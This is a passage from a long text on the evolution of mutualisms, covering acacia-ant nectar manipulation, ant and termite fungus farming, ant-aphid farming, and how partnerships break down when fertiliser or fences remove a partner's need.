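Yong also reports that the biologist Corrie Moreau wondered why new workers do not try other foods while their invertase still works. Heil answered that the nectar is the nearest food, or that nestmates feed it to them, and that a single dose is enough to disable the enzyme.

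The term "partner manipulation" implies that the effect evolved because it makes ants dependent, which is harder to establish than the effect itself. Chitinases break down fungal cell walls, and nectar proteins help keep microbes out, so the trees could have evolved the chitinase to protect their nectar, with the inhibition of the ants' invertase as a by-product. Comparing acacias that house ants with relatives that do not would help test this. If the nectar of both contains similar chitinases, but only those from ant-housing trees inhibit invertase, selection probably favoured the inhibition itself.

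The ants could presumably evolve an invertase that resists chitinase, since they have overcome another of the tree's chemicals. Beltian bodies contain substances that stop insects from digesting protein. These work against a parasitic ant, *Pseudomyrmex gracilis*, but larvae of the mutualist *P. ferrugineus* have a digestive enzyme that resists them. So either a resistant invertase is difficult to evolve, or losing invertase activity has harmed the ants too little for selection to favour a resistant form.

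### Whether dependence prevents cheating

Denison (2014), in *Drowning out the protection racket*, describes the acacia's nectar as a diet that makes the ants less able to benefit from other hosts. This may keep the ants from leaving, but it doesn't by itself make them defend the tree. An ant that cannot live elsewhere could still stay in its thorn, drink the nectar and let caterpillars eat the leaves.

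Dependence affects cheating by changing what the colony loses when the tree suffers. Suppose that defending a tree saves an amount of food G that herbivores would otherwise have cost it, and that defence uses up an amount C of the colony's own food. The colony gets a share q of the tree's food and could replace a share r of any loss from elsewhere. Counting only food, defence pays if

q(1 − r)G > C

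Suppose defending the tree prevents a loss of G = 30 and uses up C = 10 of the colony's resources. A colony that has the whole tree to itself but can replace 80 per cent of its losses elsewhere (r = 0.8) gains only 6 by defending, which is less than the 10 it uses, so it does better to stay idle. If the nectar leaves its workers unable to digest other food, r falls to 0 and the gain rises to 30. Defence is then worthwhile even if the tree cannot detect or punish idle ants.

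But by the same formula, a dependent colony should still not defend its tree if it shares the tree with several others or if few herbivores are about. When four colonies share a tree equally, each gains only 7.5, and when herbivores are few, G is small. Making a colony dependent is therefore not enough to make it defend the tree unless it also bears most of the damage.

*Host Plant Use by Competing Acacia-Ants* found that a colony of the mutualist species usually monopolises its bull-horn acacia and drives off other colonies, including those of its own species. The workers' disabled enzyme ties them to a kind of tree, not to one individual tree, since the nectar of another acacia of the same kind should feed them just as well. Rival colonies keep them from moving to neighbouring trees.

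The evolutionary record fits the idea that specialised ants rarely turn to cheating. In *How to Prevent Cheating*, Kautz, Lumbsch and colleagues (2009) built a family tree of *Pseudomyrmex* ants, including species that exploit acacias. None of the exploiters in the study descended from mutualists, so they classed them all as parasites and reserved the word "cheater" for exploiters that did. They concluded that digestive specialisation can stop mutualists from becoming cheaters, but that something else must protect the tree from parasites. The family tree cannot show how often colonies of a mutualist species are idle, because an idle colony does not found a new species.

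The nectar may also encourage defence more directly. *Extrafloral-nectar-based partner manipulation in plant–ant relationships* (Grasso, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2015) reviews evidence that a sugar-rich, nitrogen-poor diet makes ants hungrier for protein, and so more likely to attack insects on the plant. This effect may be weaker on bull-horn acacias, which also provide protein in their Beltian bodies. Grasso and colleagues suggest that other substances in nectar, such as alkaloids, could act on ants' nervous systems and make them more aggressive. Caffeine in floral nectar helps honeybees remember a flower's scent, but there is very little evidence that extrafloral nectar has similar effects on ants.

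### How ants that never defend survive

*P. gracilis* lives in the thorns of bull-horn acacias and does not defend them. It keeps its invertase as an adult, so it can feed on other plants, and uses the tree mainly for nesting. Its colonies are too small to fill a large tree, so several often share one. According to *Host Plant Use*, workers on the same tree have similar chemical coatings and do not attack one another, even when they come from different queens. In the formula, q is low and r is high, so each colony has little to gain from defending. The colonies are also short-lived and lose less if the tree declines.

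Disabling an enzyme does not keep out animals that use a plant only for housing. *Exploitation of an ant-plant mutualism by a cavity-nesting wasp* describes wasps that nest in the hollow stems of *Macaranga*, an Asian tree whose ants live in the same stems. Wasps and ants tended to be on different trees, so the wasps may be taking space that ants would have used. According to the study, if this habit is recent, the trees have had little time to evolve a response.

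Acacia species that give their ants more tend to resist parasites better. Heil, González-Teuber and colleagues (2009, *Divergent investment strategies of Acacia myrmecophytes*) compared species that provide plenty of nectar, food bodies and nesting space with species that provide less. Grasso and colleagues report that mutualistic ants occupied more than 90 per cent of the high-reward trees, while ants that do not defend their tree occupied about half of the low-reward ones. When Heil later followed one species of each type for seven months, the amount of nectar strongly predicted which kind of ant occupied a tree.

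Mutualist ants make better use of nectar than parasites do, so extra nectar gives them more active and aggressive workers, and they win more of the contests for the tree. Biologists call this screening. The result resembles partner choice, but the ants do the sorting by fighting, so the tree does not need to recognise parasites.

High-reward species may differ from others in more than their nectar, so comparing species does not settle whether nectar is the cause. Field experiments within a species support the link. González-Teuber, Silva Bueno and colleagues (2012), in *Increased Host Investment in Extrafloral Nectar (EFN) Improves the Efficiency*, found that trees with more nectar had more ants on their leaves and better protection from herbivores. The ants also kept off more nectar-stealing insects, so the extra nectar did not simply feed thieves.

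Most acacias that house ants also make less nectar when the ants defend them poorly. This hurts mutualist colonies most, because their workers have no other source of sugar, while *P. gracilis* can feed elsewhere. Making the ants dependent therefore makes nectar reductions more effective, but only against the ants that usually defend the tree.

Low-reward acacias persist even though they house more parasites. The resources they save by producing less nectar and housing may benefit them about as much as better protection would, at least where herbivores are few.

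### Plants that drop their ants' housing

Some plants reduce housing rather than food. *Cordia nodosa*, a small Amazonian tree, grows a hollow swelling for ants on each new shoot. David Edwards and colleagues reported in 2006 that when herbivores badly damaged a shoot's leaves, its swelling was more likely to wither and fall. Ants that fail to patrol a shoot therefore tend to lose the home on it but keep their homes on shoots they have protected.

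This makes the response more precise than a tree-wide one. *Reduced Responsiveness to Volatile Signals Creates a Modular Reward Provisioning* argues that plants should adjust rewards part by part when different partners occupy different parts at once, as legumes do with nodules. A plant visited by passing ants of many species should instead raise rewards throughout, to attract defenders wherever they come from.

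*Cordia*'s response is ambiguous in the same way as a legume's treatment of poor nodules, and the contract-theory argument of Weyl and colleagues applies to it. A shoot without leaves brings in no sugar, so a plant might drop its swelling even if ants had never lived there. The colony loses its housing either way. *Cordia* takes housing away after poor service, whereas acacia nectar disables the enzyme of every worker, however well her colony defends the tree.

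### Ants that sterilise their trees

Ants can manipulate plants too. A plant that flowers and sets seed has fewer resources left for new leaves and housing. Dejean, Orivel and colleagues (2013), in *Predation Success By A Plant-Ant Indirectly Favours The Growth And Fitness*, describe the resulting conflict in *Hirtella physophora*, a South American plant whose leaves form pouches for ants. The plant's seeds carry no ants, so the colony doesn't benefit from the resources that go into them. The ants destroy some of the flowers, and the plant then puts more into growth.

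Suppose a plant puts 40 units of resources into reproduction and 60 into growth, including housing for its ants. If the ants destroy all its flowers and half the freed resources go into growth, growth rises to 80 units, a gain of a third for the colony, but the plant produces no seeds that season. Mitochondria gain in the same way when they stop a plant from making pollen.

In Africa, the ant *Crematogaster nigriceps* sterilises whistling-thorn acacias. Some trees still reproduce, particularly those with small colonies. Territorial fights between colonies can leave too few workers to destroy every flower, so a tree may set seed until its colony recovers. Fruit on these trees is therefore not evidence that the ants have evolved restraint.

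*Hirtella* also seems to limit what ants gain by destroying its flowers. Pierre-Jean Malé and colleagues reported in 2014 that plants invested less in ant housing after the researchers removed many of their flowers.

How much sterilisation harms a tree also depends on when it happens. Palmer and colleagues (2010) object that most theory assesses each partner's harms and benefits separately, ignoring the host's age and its other partners. Whistling-thorn trees live much longer than the ant colonies on them and can house several ant species in turn. Using long-term data from Kenya, Palmer and colleagues estimated that trees left more offspring with a sequence of partners that included a steriliser and a poor defender than with the best defender alone. A young tree that produces few seeds anyway loses little if ants sterilise it while helping it to survive.

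This makes it risky to call an ant a parasite after observing it on a tree for only a year or two. Sterilisation can still harm the tree, because a tree that kept the same sterilising ant all its life would produce no seeds.

The steriliser, *C. nigriceps*, persists partly because it is one of the better colonisers of empty trees. *Extreme specificity in obligate mutualism* explains that four ant species compete for whistling-thorns, and that the two best at taking over occupied trees are not the best at colonising empty ones. Selection among the ants therefore favours those that reach trees and hold them, whether or not the trees can still reproduce.

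*A symbiotic aphid selfishly manipulates attending ants via dopamine in honeydew* proposes that such manipulation by both sides can hold a partnership together, because each becomes more dependent on what the other provides. Acacia nectar fits this proposal, since it gives ants a larger stake in the tree's health. Sterilisation fits poorly, because it gives the ants more housing without making the tree more dependent on them, and it removes the seeds the tree needs to reproduce.

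### How the ants fare

The mutualist ants' lineage has persisted, and parasites have not driven it off the trees that give the most. But it depends on the acacias to survive, because its workers need predigested nectar and could not live on other kinds of plant if their queens settled there.

Whether the ants do better than they would alone is as hard to test as it is for *Buchnera*, since a colony of *P. ferrugineus* would now fail without an acacia. A fairer test would compare two colonies on similar trees, one whose workers took sucrose as their first meal and one whose workers took nectar. The first colony could collect sugar from neighbouring plants but might defend its tree less. Workers do not normally reproduce, so the relevant measure is how many new queens and males each colony sends out. If the second colony sent out as many as the first, losing the enzyme would have done the ants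 no evolutionary harm.

The ants have lost some autonomy because adult workers cannot choose their food. Grasso and colleagues think this is a disadvantage, at least for returning to free living. But the colony still controls its own reproduction, and its young queens leave without the tree's help, whereas *Buchnera* can do neither. The tree must also re-establish its control over each generation of ants, starting with their first meal.

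## Fungi and aphids farmed by ants and termites

Some ants and termites farm their partners and eat them, whereas acacias control what their ants eat but do not eat the ants. Farming here means controlling another species' food, dispersal and reproduction in order to harvest it. A book edited by Schultz, Gawne and Peregrine estimates that farming has evolved at least 15 times in insects.

Farming goes further than sanctioning because a farmer controls where its partners live and breed, even when they perform well. A pea cuts the carbon supply to a poorly performing nodule, but rhizobia from the good nodules return to the soil and enter other plants without the pea's help. Farming also differs from predation because the farmer's work increases the number of partners it can harvest, while a grouper does nothing to raise the fish it eats.

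| Pair | Food | Dispersal | Reproduction | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leafcutter ants and fungus | Ants supply leaves | Young queens carry the fungus | Ants replant it, and it rarely makes mushrooms | Swollen food bodies |
| Termites and fungus | Termites supply dead plant matter | Most new colonies collect spores outside the nest | Termites replant it, but it can also make mushrooms | Spores, and a mixture of fungus and decayed plants |
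| Ants and aphids on leaves | Aphids feed themselves | Ants hinder it | Ants have little control | Honeydew and surplus aphids |
| Ants and root aphids | Aphids feed themselves on roots in the nest | Aphids rarely go far | Ants look after the eggs | Honeydew, and probably aphids |

Leafcutter ants fit the definition completely, but ants that tend aphids on leaves fit only part of it. A colony can switch from guarding its aphids to hunting them.

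### How leafcutters grow their crop

Leafcutter ants cannot live on leaves, so they grow a fungus that can. Workers carry fresh pieces of leaf into the nest, chew them smaller and add droplets of their own faeces, according to *Leaf-cutting ant fungi produce cell wall degrading pectinase complexes*. They then plant tufts of fungus from an older part of the garden on the new material. They also weed out the spores of *Escovopsis*, a parasitic fungus that destroys neglected gardens. Many of these ants carry bacteria on their bodies that make antibiotics against it.

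The crop grows clusters of swollen, nutrient-rich tips called gongylidia, which workers eat and feed to the larvae. Little and Currie (2009), in *Parasites may help stabilize cooperative relationships*, describe these as giving the fungus no apparent direct benefit, since it can grow without them and they do not protect it from the parasite. Selection can still favour them because of how the fungus spreads. A young queen leaving to start a nest carries a little of her mother's fungus in her mouth, as the entomologist Ted Schultz told Golembiewski (2024), so a fungus that feeds its colony well is likely to have its descendants carried to new nests by more queens.

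*Monoculture of Leafcutter Ant Gardens* reports that 28 queens' pellets from a Texan species each grew into an average of about 540 separate fungal colonies in the laboratory. Most of these probably began as clumps of cells, so a pellet may contain at least several thousand cells. DNA fingerprinting found only one strain in each nest, apart from small differences caused by new mutations, so relatedness within a garden is close to 1. Nearly all transmission is from mother ant colony to daughter colony. A symbiont benefits most from helping its host under these conditions.

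### Which partner became dependent first

In *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture*, Schultz and colleagues (2024) used more than 2,000 gene regions to build dated evolutionary trees of 475 fungi and 276 ants. They estimate that the partnership began about 66 million years ago, when an asteroid impact interrupted photosynthesis and fungi flourished on the dead matter. About 27 million years ago, one population of the farmed fungi became unable to live without ants.

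This may have happened because the ants moved away from the crop's wild relatives. *Dry habitats were crucibles of domestication in the evolution of agriculture* (2017) found that the ancestors of most major groups of farming ants probably lived in dry or seasonally dry places, while the fungi are most abundant in rainforest. A crop that ants carried into a savannah could no longer exchange genes with wild fungi. Human farmers often isolate crops from wild plants too, to keep the traits they have selected.

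The ants probably became dependent much earlier. According to *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis*, farming probably became irreversible when the ants lost the ability to make the amino acid arginine, which they now get from the fungus. The main crop was fully domesticated only about 30 million years after farming began. So for a long time the ants needed a fungus while many of the fungi they grew could still live without ants, which shows that the farmer can be the more dependent partner.

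### Where the crop has power

Insects confine their inherited bacteria to special cells, but leafcutter ants grow their fungus in open gardens, where a worker could in principle plant a second strain. The fungus already there prevents this by rejecting other strains. In *Mutualistic fungi control crop diversity in fungus-growing ants* (2005), Poulsen and Boomsma put together fragments of fungus from neighbouring colonies and found that the more the strains differed genetically, the more strongly they rejected each other.

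The compounds responsible pass through the ants' guts intact, so the droppings of an ant that has eaten the resident strain provoke the same hostile reaction in other strains. Ants spread these droppings wherever they plant new fungus, which keeps rival strains out of the garden. Poulsen and Currie (2010), in *Symbiont Interactions in a Tripartite Mutualism*, suggest that hostility between strains may also limit which antibiotic-producing bacteria a colony can keep.

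The crop clearly benefits from excluding rivals, because any help it gives the ants then benefits only its own clone. It is less clear whether the ants benefit. A single strain wastes no resources competing with others, but several strains might resist disease better or digest a wider range of leaves. *Ants farm subterranean aphids mostly in single clone groups* (Ivens, Kronauer and colleagues, 2012) describes the same asymmetry in farming partnerships generally. Theory predicts that symbionts should avoid sharing a host with other strains, while hosts need not always prefer a single strain.

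The ants and the fungus also have conflicting interests in mushrooms, which spread the fungus's spores but use resources that could have gone into food for the ants. Ulrich Mueller analysed this conflict in 2002, along with one over the ants' offspring. Only young queens carry the fungus, so sons don't help it spread, just as they don't help *Wolbachia*, and the fungus would gain if colonies raised more daughters. It is unknown whether any cultivated fungus has evolved a way to cause this.

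Leafcutter ants seem to have mostly won the conflict with their fungus over mushrooms, which it rarely produces. The conflict continues in *Mycocepurus smithii*, an ant that farms a less domesticated fungus. A carbohydrate-rich diet makes this fungus grow more edible threads but also more mushrooms, which the ants do not eat. Adding some protein suppresses the mushrooms, but too much slows the growth of the threads. The ants can therefore limit the fungus's reproduction through its diet, but only by accepting a smaller harvest.

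### How termites end up with one strain

Some African and Asian termites also grow fungi of the genus *Termitomyces*. This farming began only once, about 31 million years ago, and neither partner has returned to living alone, according to *Fungiculture or Termite Husbandry?*. The termites feed the fungus dead plant material. *The Longevity of Colonies of Fungus-Growing Termites* (Wisselink, Aanen and van ’t Padje, 2020) explains that they eat its asexual spores and the mixture of fungus and decayed plants, and use some of the spores to plant new gardens.

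Most young termite colonies do not inherit a crop. Their first workers bring in spores from outside, often of several strains, so relatedness in a new garden can be low. An established colony nevertheless has only one strain. Duur Aanen and colleagues reported in 2009 that neighbouring threads of fungus fuse when they belong to the same clone, and that fused networks make spores more efficiently. A common strain meets its own clone more often than a rare one does, so it makes more spores for its size. The termites then plant more of it, until it is the only strain left.

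Suppose two strains begin with 60 and 40 per cent of a garden, and each strain's efficiency at producing spores is proportional to its share. The next planting then contains spores in the ratio 0.6² to 0.4², or 69 to 31 per cent. Over the following three plantings, the more common strain's share rises to 84, 96 and 99.8 per cent. If efficiency did not depend on share, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

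The strain that was common at the start takes over, even if another strain would feed the termites better. After that, the advantage of being common protects cooperation. A mutant that makes fewer spores starts out rare, fuses less well than the resident strain and gives the termites little to replant. The fungus within a termite nest is therefore almost as closely related as the fungus within a leafcutter nest, although termites don't pass their crop from parent to offspring.

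The termites must still keep out other species of fungus. *You don’t have the guts* found no fall in fungal diversity along the gut of *Macrotermes bellicosus*, although many biologists had thought that passing all the plant material through the gut killed the contaminants. Other fungi multiplied rapidly when the researchers removed the workers from pieces of garden, so the workers must suppress them in some other way.

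The termite partnership is also hard to describe as one species farming another. *Fungiculture or Termite Husbandry?* argues that the termites could equally be seen as the fungus's domestic animals. The termites gather the fungus's food, mix it with fungal enzymes in their guts, and house the fungus through dry seasons when it would survive poorly outside. The definition of farming allows each partner to manage the other.

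### How crop disease can hold ant and crop together

Little and Currie proposed that *Escovopsis* helps stabilise the ants' partnership with their fungus, because a partner that gives less leaves the garden open to disease. They tested this in small colonies by combining cheating with infection. In one species, they replaced two of each colony's four workers with males, which eat the crop but do not tend it, to imitate ants that neglect the garden. In a leafcutter species, they removed many of the food bodies from the gardens to imitate a fungus that provides less food.

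After three days, cheating by either partner had done little or no harm to healthy gardens, but infected gardens with a cheating partner lost significantly more than infected gardens without one. When the ants cheated, this was because fewer workers were left to weed. The reason is less clear when the fungus cheated. Little and Currie suggest that workers without their best food had less energy for weeding, or that they put less effort into a garden that fed them badly.

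A simple condition captures the argument. If giving less saves a partner C, infection strikes with probability p and giving less makes an infection cost that partner an extra D, then cheating fails to pay when

pD > C

*Escovopsis* infects more than 75 per cent of colonies in some populations. At that rate, cheating is a net loss if the extra damage from an infection is more than a third larger than the saving. If only 10 per cent of colonies were infected, the damage would have to be more than ten times the saving.

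The researchers simulated a game in which partners meet repeatedly. Individuals that always cooperated lost to those that always cheated unless parasites affected at least 51 per cent of the population. When the population also included players that copied their partner's last move, and so could retaliate, unconditional cooperators persisted at an infection rate of 10 per cent. Above 35 per cent, they did better than the retaliators.

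The simulations make the experiment look like stronger evidence than it is. A real colony that raises males loses garden but gains offspring, and the experiment measured only the garden. Little and Currie defend garden size as a guide to fitness because larger gardens support more workers and more reproductive ants. But that leaves open whether a slightly male-heavy colony would be fitter overall. The experiment does show that disease can make neglect much more harmful, even when neither partner detects or punishes the neglect.

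### When ants milk aphids and when they eat them

Ants that tend aphids for honeydew drive off ladybirds and other enemies, clean the aphids' colony and sometimes carry aphids to better feeding places. They also eat some of the aphids for protein.

Offenberg (2001) tested what makes the ants switch. He used a stick to connect a laboratory nest of about 500 black garden ants, *Lasius niger*, to bean plants infested with black bean aphids, and filmed the ants walking home. He also fed the colony honey, dead insects, both or neither, and repeated each diet three times. The dead insects had no significant effect, but honey changed almost everything he measured except the number of ants on the stick.

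| | Without honey | With honey |
|---|---|---|
| Returning ants full of honeydew | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Returning ants carrying an aphid | 1.9% | 12.1% |
| Weight of aphids taken per half hour | 0.144 mg | 1.196 mg |
| Ants tending the aphids | 125 | 14 |
| Weight of aphids left afterwards | 199 mg | 100 mg |

A second nest gave similar results, with the ants taking about 51 aphids an hour when honey was available and 12 when it was not. Offenberg thinks that ants secure their sugar supply first, because workers need sugar for all their activity, and only then treat the aphids as meat. The ants did not need to become hostile to the aphids to kill more of them, because honey replaced the sugar that live aphids supplied.

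The switch can also happen without outside honey, when the aphids themselves produce too much sugar. Sakata (1995), in *Density‐dependent predation of the ant Lasius niger*, watched ants on chestnut trees with two kinds of aphid, *Lachnus tropicalis* and *Myzocallis kuricola*. *Lachnus* gave the ants more honeydew per unit of time. As the number of *Lachnus* per ant rose, the ants killed more of the poorer producer, *Myzocallis*. A rise in the number of *Myzocallis* per ant had no significant effect.

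Ants don't need to count aphids to produce this result. In *Should aphids attract or repel ants?*, Sakata and Hashimoto (2000) propose that a worker does not attack an aphid marked by a nestmate who has collected its honeydew. Ants visit nearly all the aphids when there are few, but when there are too many, some go unmarked and workers treat those as prey. Less attractive aphids get fewer visits, so ants attack more of them. The hypothesis fits Sakata's earlier observation that ants were less likely to eat aphids that had fed their nestmates, although no one has identified the mark.

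Sakata and Hashimoto then put two other aphid species together on bean seedlings for five days, with five small colonies each of the ants *Lasius niger* and *Pristomyrmex*. The ants favoured *Aphis craccivora* and avoided *Megoura crassicauda*. On shared seedlings, *Lasius niger* exterminated *Megoura* in two of five trials and *Pristomyrmex* did so in all five. The beans also have nectar glands, and ants that came for nectar attacked *Megoura* even where it lived alone.

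If ants eat aphids that are less attractive than the best sugar source nearby, an aphid does well by being the best source or by keeping ants away, and poorly in between. This may be why ants tend only 117 of the 479 aphid species in the Rocky Mountains. *Megoura* seems to keep ants away, because ants stayed off plants that it occupied but collected its honeydew from the floor.

Ants sometimes keep tending their partners when they have another source of sugar. In *Ant-Homoptera interaction*, Del-Claro and Oliveira (1993) offered honey solution to ants tending treehoppers, which also excrete honeydew. Visits to the honey increased steadily, but the ants kept tending the treehoppers nearly as much as before, probably because the treehoppers released honeydew faster. Petry (2012) lists seven studies in which other carbohydrates reduced tending and three in which they did not. Offenberg's result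 is therefore common but not universal, and a partner that can raise its output may avoid being abandoned.

Ant larvae need protein to grow, so their presence in a colony also affects aphid numbers. In *Ant Larval Demand Reduces Aphid Colony Growth Rates in an Ant-Aphid Interaction*, plants visited by ant colonies with larvae had on average 118.5 aphids after a week, about a fifth fewer than the 147.4 on plants without ants. Plants visited by colonies without larvae had 145.6, which was not significantly different from having no ants. Offenberg suggests that a colony with plenty of meat raises more larvae instead of hunting less, which may explain why his dead insects made no difference.

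### How ants keep aphids from leaving

A crowded aphid colony normally produces some winged young that fly to new plants, so the ants tending it lose a source of honeydew. Ants sometimes bite the wings off, and some ant secretions make young aphids less likely to develop wings.

Tom Oliver and colleagues reported in 2007 that ants also slow wingless aphids. Aphids walked more slowly over a surface that ants had walked on, and the ants' presence made it harder for them to leave an unsuitable patch. The researchers offered two interpretations. If aphids walk mainly to escape predators, they could be using the ants' scent as a sign of safety, and staying would benefit them. If they walk mainly to escape crowding, the scent keeps them where they do worse. Counting the young that slowed aphids leave in each situation would distinguish the two interpretations.

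Aphids that rely on ants also tend to lose their own defences over evolutionary time. In *The Ants* (1990), Bert Hölldobler and Edward Wilson describe how species that ants tend often have shorter cornicles, the tubes that release defensive secretions, and less protective wax. These weaker defences leave the aphids more vulnerable if the ants stop coming.

The aphids also have some influence over the ants. Dopamine in the honeydew of one species, *Macrosiphoniella yomogicola*, seems to make the ants that tend it more aggressive, and so better guards. But aggressive ants are also a danger to the aphids, and dopamine does not protect aphids that are surplus to the ants' needs.

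### Aphids in underground chambers

The yellow meadow ant, *Lasius flavus*, rarely forages above ground. It houses several species of root aphid in chambers built around the roots of grasses and herbs. Aniek Ivens and colleagues found that the aphids live mostly in groups of a single clone, and they raise the possibility in their paper's title that this is prudent husbandry for both sugar and protein. Ivens and colleagues also reported in 2012 that these aphids reproduce mainly without sex and seldom move far.

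The ants also care for the aphids' eggs. *Lasius flavus ants protect root aphid eggs from predators and pathogens* (2025) tested whether workers retrieve the eggs, guard them against soil predators and fungi, and help the young reach a host plant. It found that workers protect the eggs through the winter. This is closer to leafcutter farming than anything that happens between ants and aphids on a bean plant, because the ants affect the next generation as well as the present one. However, the aphids still feed themselves, and their plants grow whether or not ants live below.

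When ants keep aphid clones apart, all the aphids in a chamber can be genetically identical. If the ants then eat a surplus aphid, its genes survive in the others, which may also get more sap. Selection would do little to favour aphids that resist the ants, as long as the clone as a whole does well. In a mixed chamber, a strain that produced less honeydew and hid better could spread at the expense of the rest.

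### What the aphids gain and lose

Whether tending benefits aphids depends mostly on how many enemies they have. In a laboratory study, *Cost and benefit of ant attendance for Aphis craccivora*, ants made ladybird larvae leave plants sooner and reduced the proportion of aphids the larvae ate. When a plant had five aphids, each excreted honeydew twice as often if ants were present, but with 100 aphids there was no such increase. More frequent excretion can harm aphids. Ants reduce the adult size and fertility of *Tuberculatus quercicola*, an aphid that lives on oaks.

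The benefit can be much larger than this. When researchers kept black garden ants away from mealybugs, which also produce honeydew, the mealybug population fell by 94 per cent because ladybirds and lacewings ate them. In experiments without natural enemies, Sakata and Hashimoto found that ants had no significant effect on *Aphis craccivora*, and Offenberg found that ants halved the weight of aphids when honey was available. Most measurements of the harm ants do to aphids come from laboratories without predators, which makes ants look worse for aphids than they are outdoors. Offenberg also gave the ants unlimited honey, which is more than most wild colonies find.

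A clone of aphids can gain from ants even if each of its members becomes more likely to die. Suppose an untended clone grows to 100 aphids and predators eat 60, leaving 40. With ants protecting it, the clone grows to 300 and the ants eat 200 as surplus, leaving 100. Biologists would rightly call this a mutualism, because the tended clone has two and a half times as many survivors, even though each member's chance of surviving has fallen from 40 to 33 per cent.

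There is a stronger case that the leafcutters' fungus has gained, because ants have spread it across much of the Americas and supply it with leaves it could not reach itself, although it has lost its autonomy. The leafcutters' crop has no wild population left for comparison, so a fair test would compare the crops of less specialised ants with free-living relatives of those crops in the same forest.

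Neither comparison measures the interests of individuals. A fungus almost certainly has no experiences that could go well or badly, and nobody knows whether an aphid does. If aphids can suffer, the 200 that the ants ate suffered, but the clone's fitness is the same either way.

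## What happens when the stronger partner stops needing the weaker

After Offenberg gave his ants honey, they still needed sugar but no longer needed aphids to supply it, and they ate many more of the aphids. A partner can have three kinds of need, and any of them can end while the others continue. It may need a service, such as sugar, nitrogen or defence. It may need a particular supplier, because no other source is as good. It may also need the supplier's willing cooperation, which in organisms without a will means that a supplier will provide less or leave if it gets too little in return.

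### Clover in fertilised soil

Nitrogen fertiliser gives legumes what their rhizobia would otherwise supply. At the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, researchers have fertilised one plot in each of six pairs since 1989 and left the other alone. After 22 years, Weese, Heath and colleagues grew clover in a greenhouse with rhizobia from both kinds of plot (*Long‐term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less‐cooperative mutualists*, 2015). Plants with rhizobia from fertilised soil produced 17 to 30 per cent less biomass and had less chlorophyll. Klinger, Lau and Heath later found signs of recent selection on the bacteria's symbiosis genes in the fertilised plots, so the rhizobia probably did not become less cooperative by chance.

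Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, returned to the plots after 33 years and tested whole soil instead of single strains. Clover seedlings given soil from fertilised plots but no added nitrogen produced 55 per cent less biomass than the others. The rhizobium that most often lives in clover was about a third as common in the fertilised soil, and seedlings were less likely to form nodules where it was scarce. The nodules that did form were much more likely to contain a poor version of the plasmid, a separate piece of DNA that carries the symbiosis genes.

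Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to rarer partners and half to worse ones, although they estimated the effects at 0.44 standard deviations of plant growth for rarity and 0.25 for quality. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, and the effect of quality narrowly missed significance. Fertiliser harmed clover's main partner, but the genus *Rhizobium* as a whole did not become rarer in the soil, so some of the partner's relatives prospered.

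Sanctions did not prevent this decline, although legumes can keep imposing them when they have plenty of nitrogen. In *Efficiency of partner choice and sanctions in Lotus*, Regus, Gano and colleagues (2014) grew a wild Californian legume with mixtures of a helpful bacterial strain and one that fixed little or no nitrogen. Half the plants also got enough nitrate to maximise their growth without bacteria. The unhelpful strain entered only 13 per cent of the nodules analysed, although on its own it formed at least as many nodules as the helpful strains. Fertiliser did not detectably change this share or the advantage that helpful strains had inside the nodules. In one of the two experiments, the fertilised plants grew no better with bacteria than without them, yet they still favoured the helpful strains.

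The result covers only the short term. Each experiment lasted eight weeks and used plants from nitrogen-poor dunes. The researchers cultured nodules from only three or four plants per treatment, so they could have missed a modest weakening. Over many generations, plants might lose their control, improve it or stop forming nodules. Regus and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Kiers, Hutton and Denison, in which soybean varieties bred over decades seemed to have weaker defences against poor strains.

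Rhizobia can become less helpful even if sanctions stay as strong as before, because sanctions affect only bacteria inside nodules. Suppose a helpful strain leaves 50 per cent more descendants than its rival in nodules but 10 per cent fewer in open soil. If 30 per cent of all descendants come from nodules, the helpful strain has a net gain of 8 per cent (15 minus 7), so it spreads. If only 10 per cent come from nodules, it has a net loss of 4 per cent (5 minus 9), so it declines.

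Fertiliser could cause such a shift by helping other plants crowd out the clover. *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment*, from the research institute GEMS, reports that added nitrogen reduces both light and the number of legumes, and that it is unclear whether these changes or the nitrogen itself make rhizobia less helpful. Bedwell and colleagues also leave open whether weaker sanctions contributed.

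Other suppliers of nutrients also do badly when their partners get those nutrients elsewhere. Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile (2016), in *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms*, combined many studies of partnerships such as those between plants and mycorrhizal fungi. Added nutrients almost always benefited the partner that photosynthesises at the expense of the one that does not.

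### Acacias behind fences

Whistling-thorn acacias in Kenya provide less for their ants when they need them less. Since 1995, fences have kept wild herbivores heavier than 15 kilograms out of six large plots, while six similar plots have stayed open. In *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores*, Palmer, Stanton and colleagues (2008) found that in 2005 the fenced trees had fewer working nectar glands and fewer of the swollen thorns in which ants nest than trees in the open plots. The trees were 47 to 70 years old, so the difference could not have evolved since the fences went up. Individual trees were producing less for ants because large animals no longer browsed them.

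The change was hardest on *Crematogaster mimosae*, the most common ant on these trees and a strong defender. It drinks the nectar and raises its young only in the thorns. Its share of the trees fell by more than 30 per cent, and its average colony shrank by 47 per cent. Its workers responded half as strongly when researchers disturbed the tree, and they were twice as likely to tend scale insects, which suck the tree's sap and excrete honeydew.

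*C. sjostedti*, a weaker defender that takes little nectar, doubled its share of the trees. It nests in holes made by wood-boring beetles and encourages the beetles to attack its tree. When researchers removed it, beetle attack fell by 77 per cent over 18 months. In eight years of records on more than 1,750 trees, those with *C. sjostedti* grew more slowly and died at twice the rate of the others.

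From this, Palmer and colleagues infer that losing large herbivores will harm the trees, although they did not directly compare the survival of fenced and unfenced trees. If they are right, the trees still needed ants, because the fences kept out elephants and giraffes but not beetles. The trees' production of rewards responds to browsing, so it fell even though the ants were still useful against the beetles.

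Two other ants kept their share of the fenced trees without becoming more useful to them. *C. nigriceps*, the ant that sterilises its trees, also prunes their shoots, and the trees it occupied kept nearly all their nectar glands and thorns. Palmer and colleagues suggest that pruning has the same effect on a tree as browsing. *Tetraponera penzigi* destroys its tree's nectar glands and lives on scraps such as pollen, so a drop in nectar did not affect it.

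### When another supplier takes over

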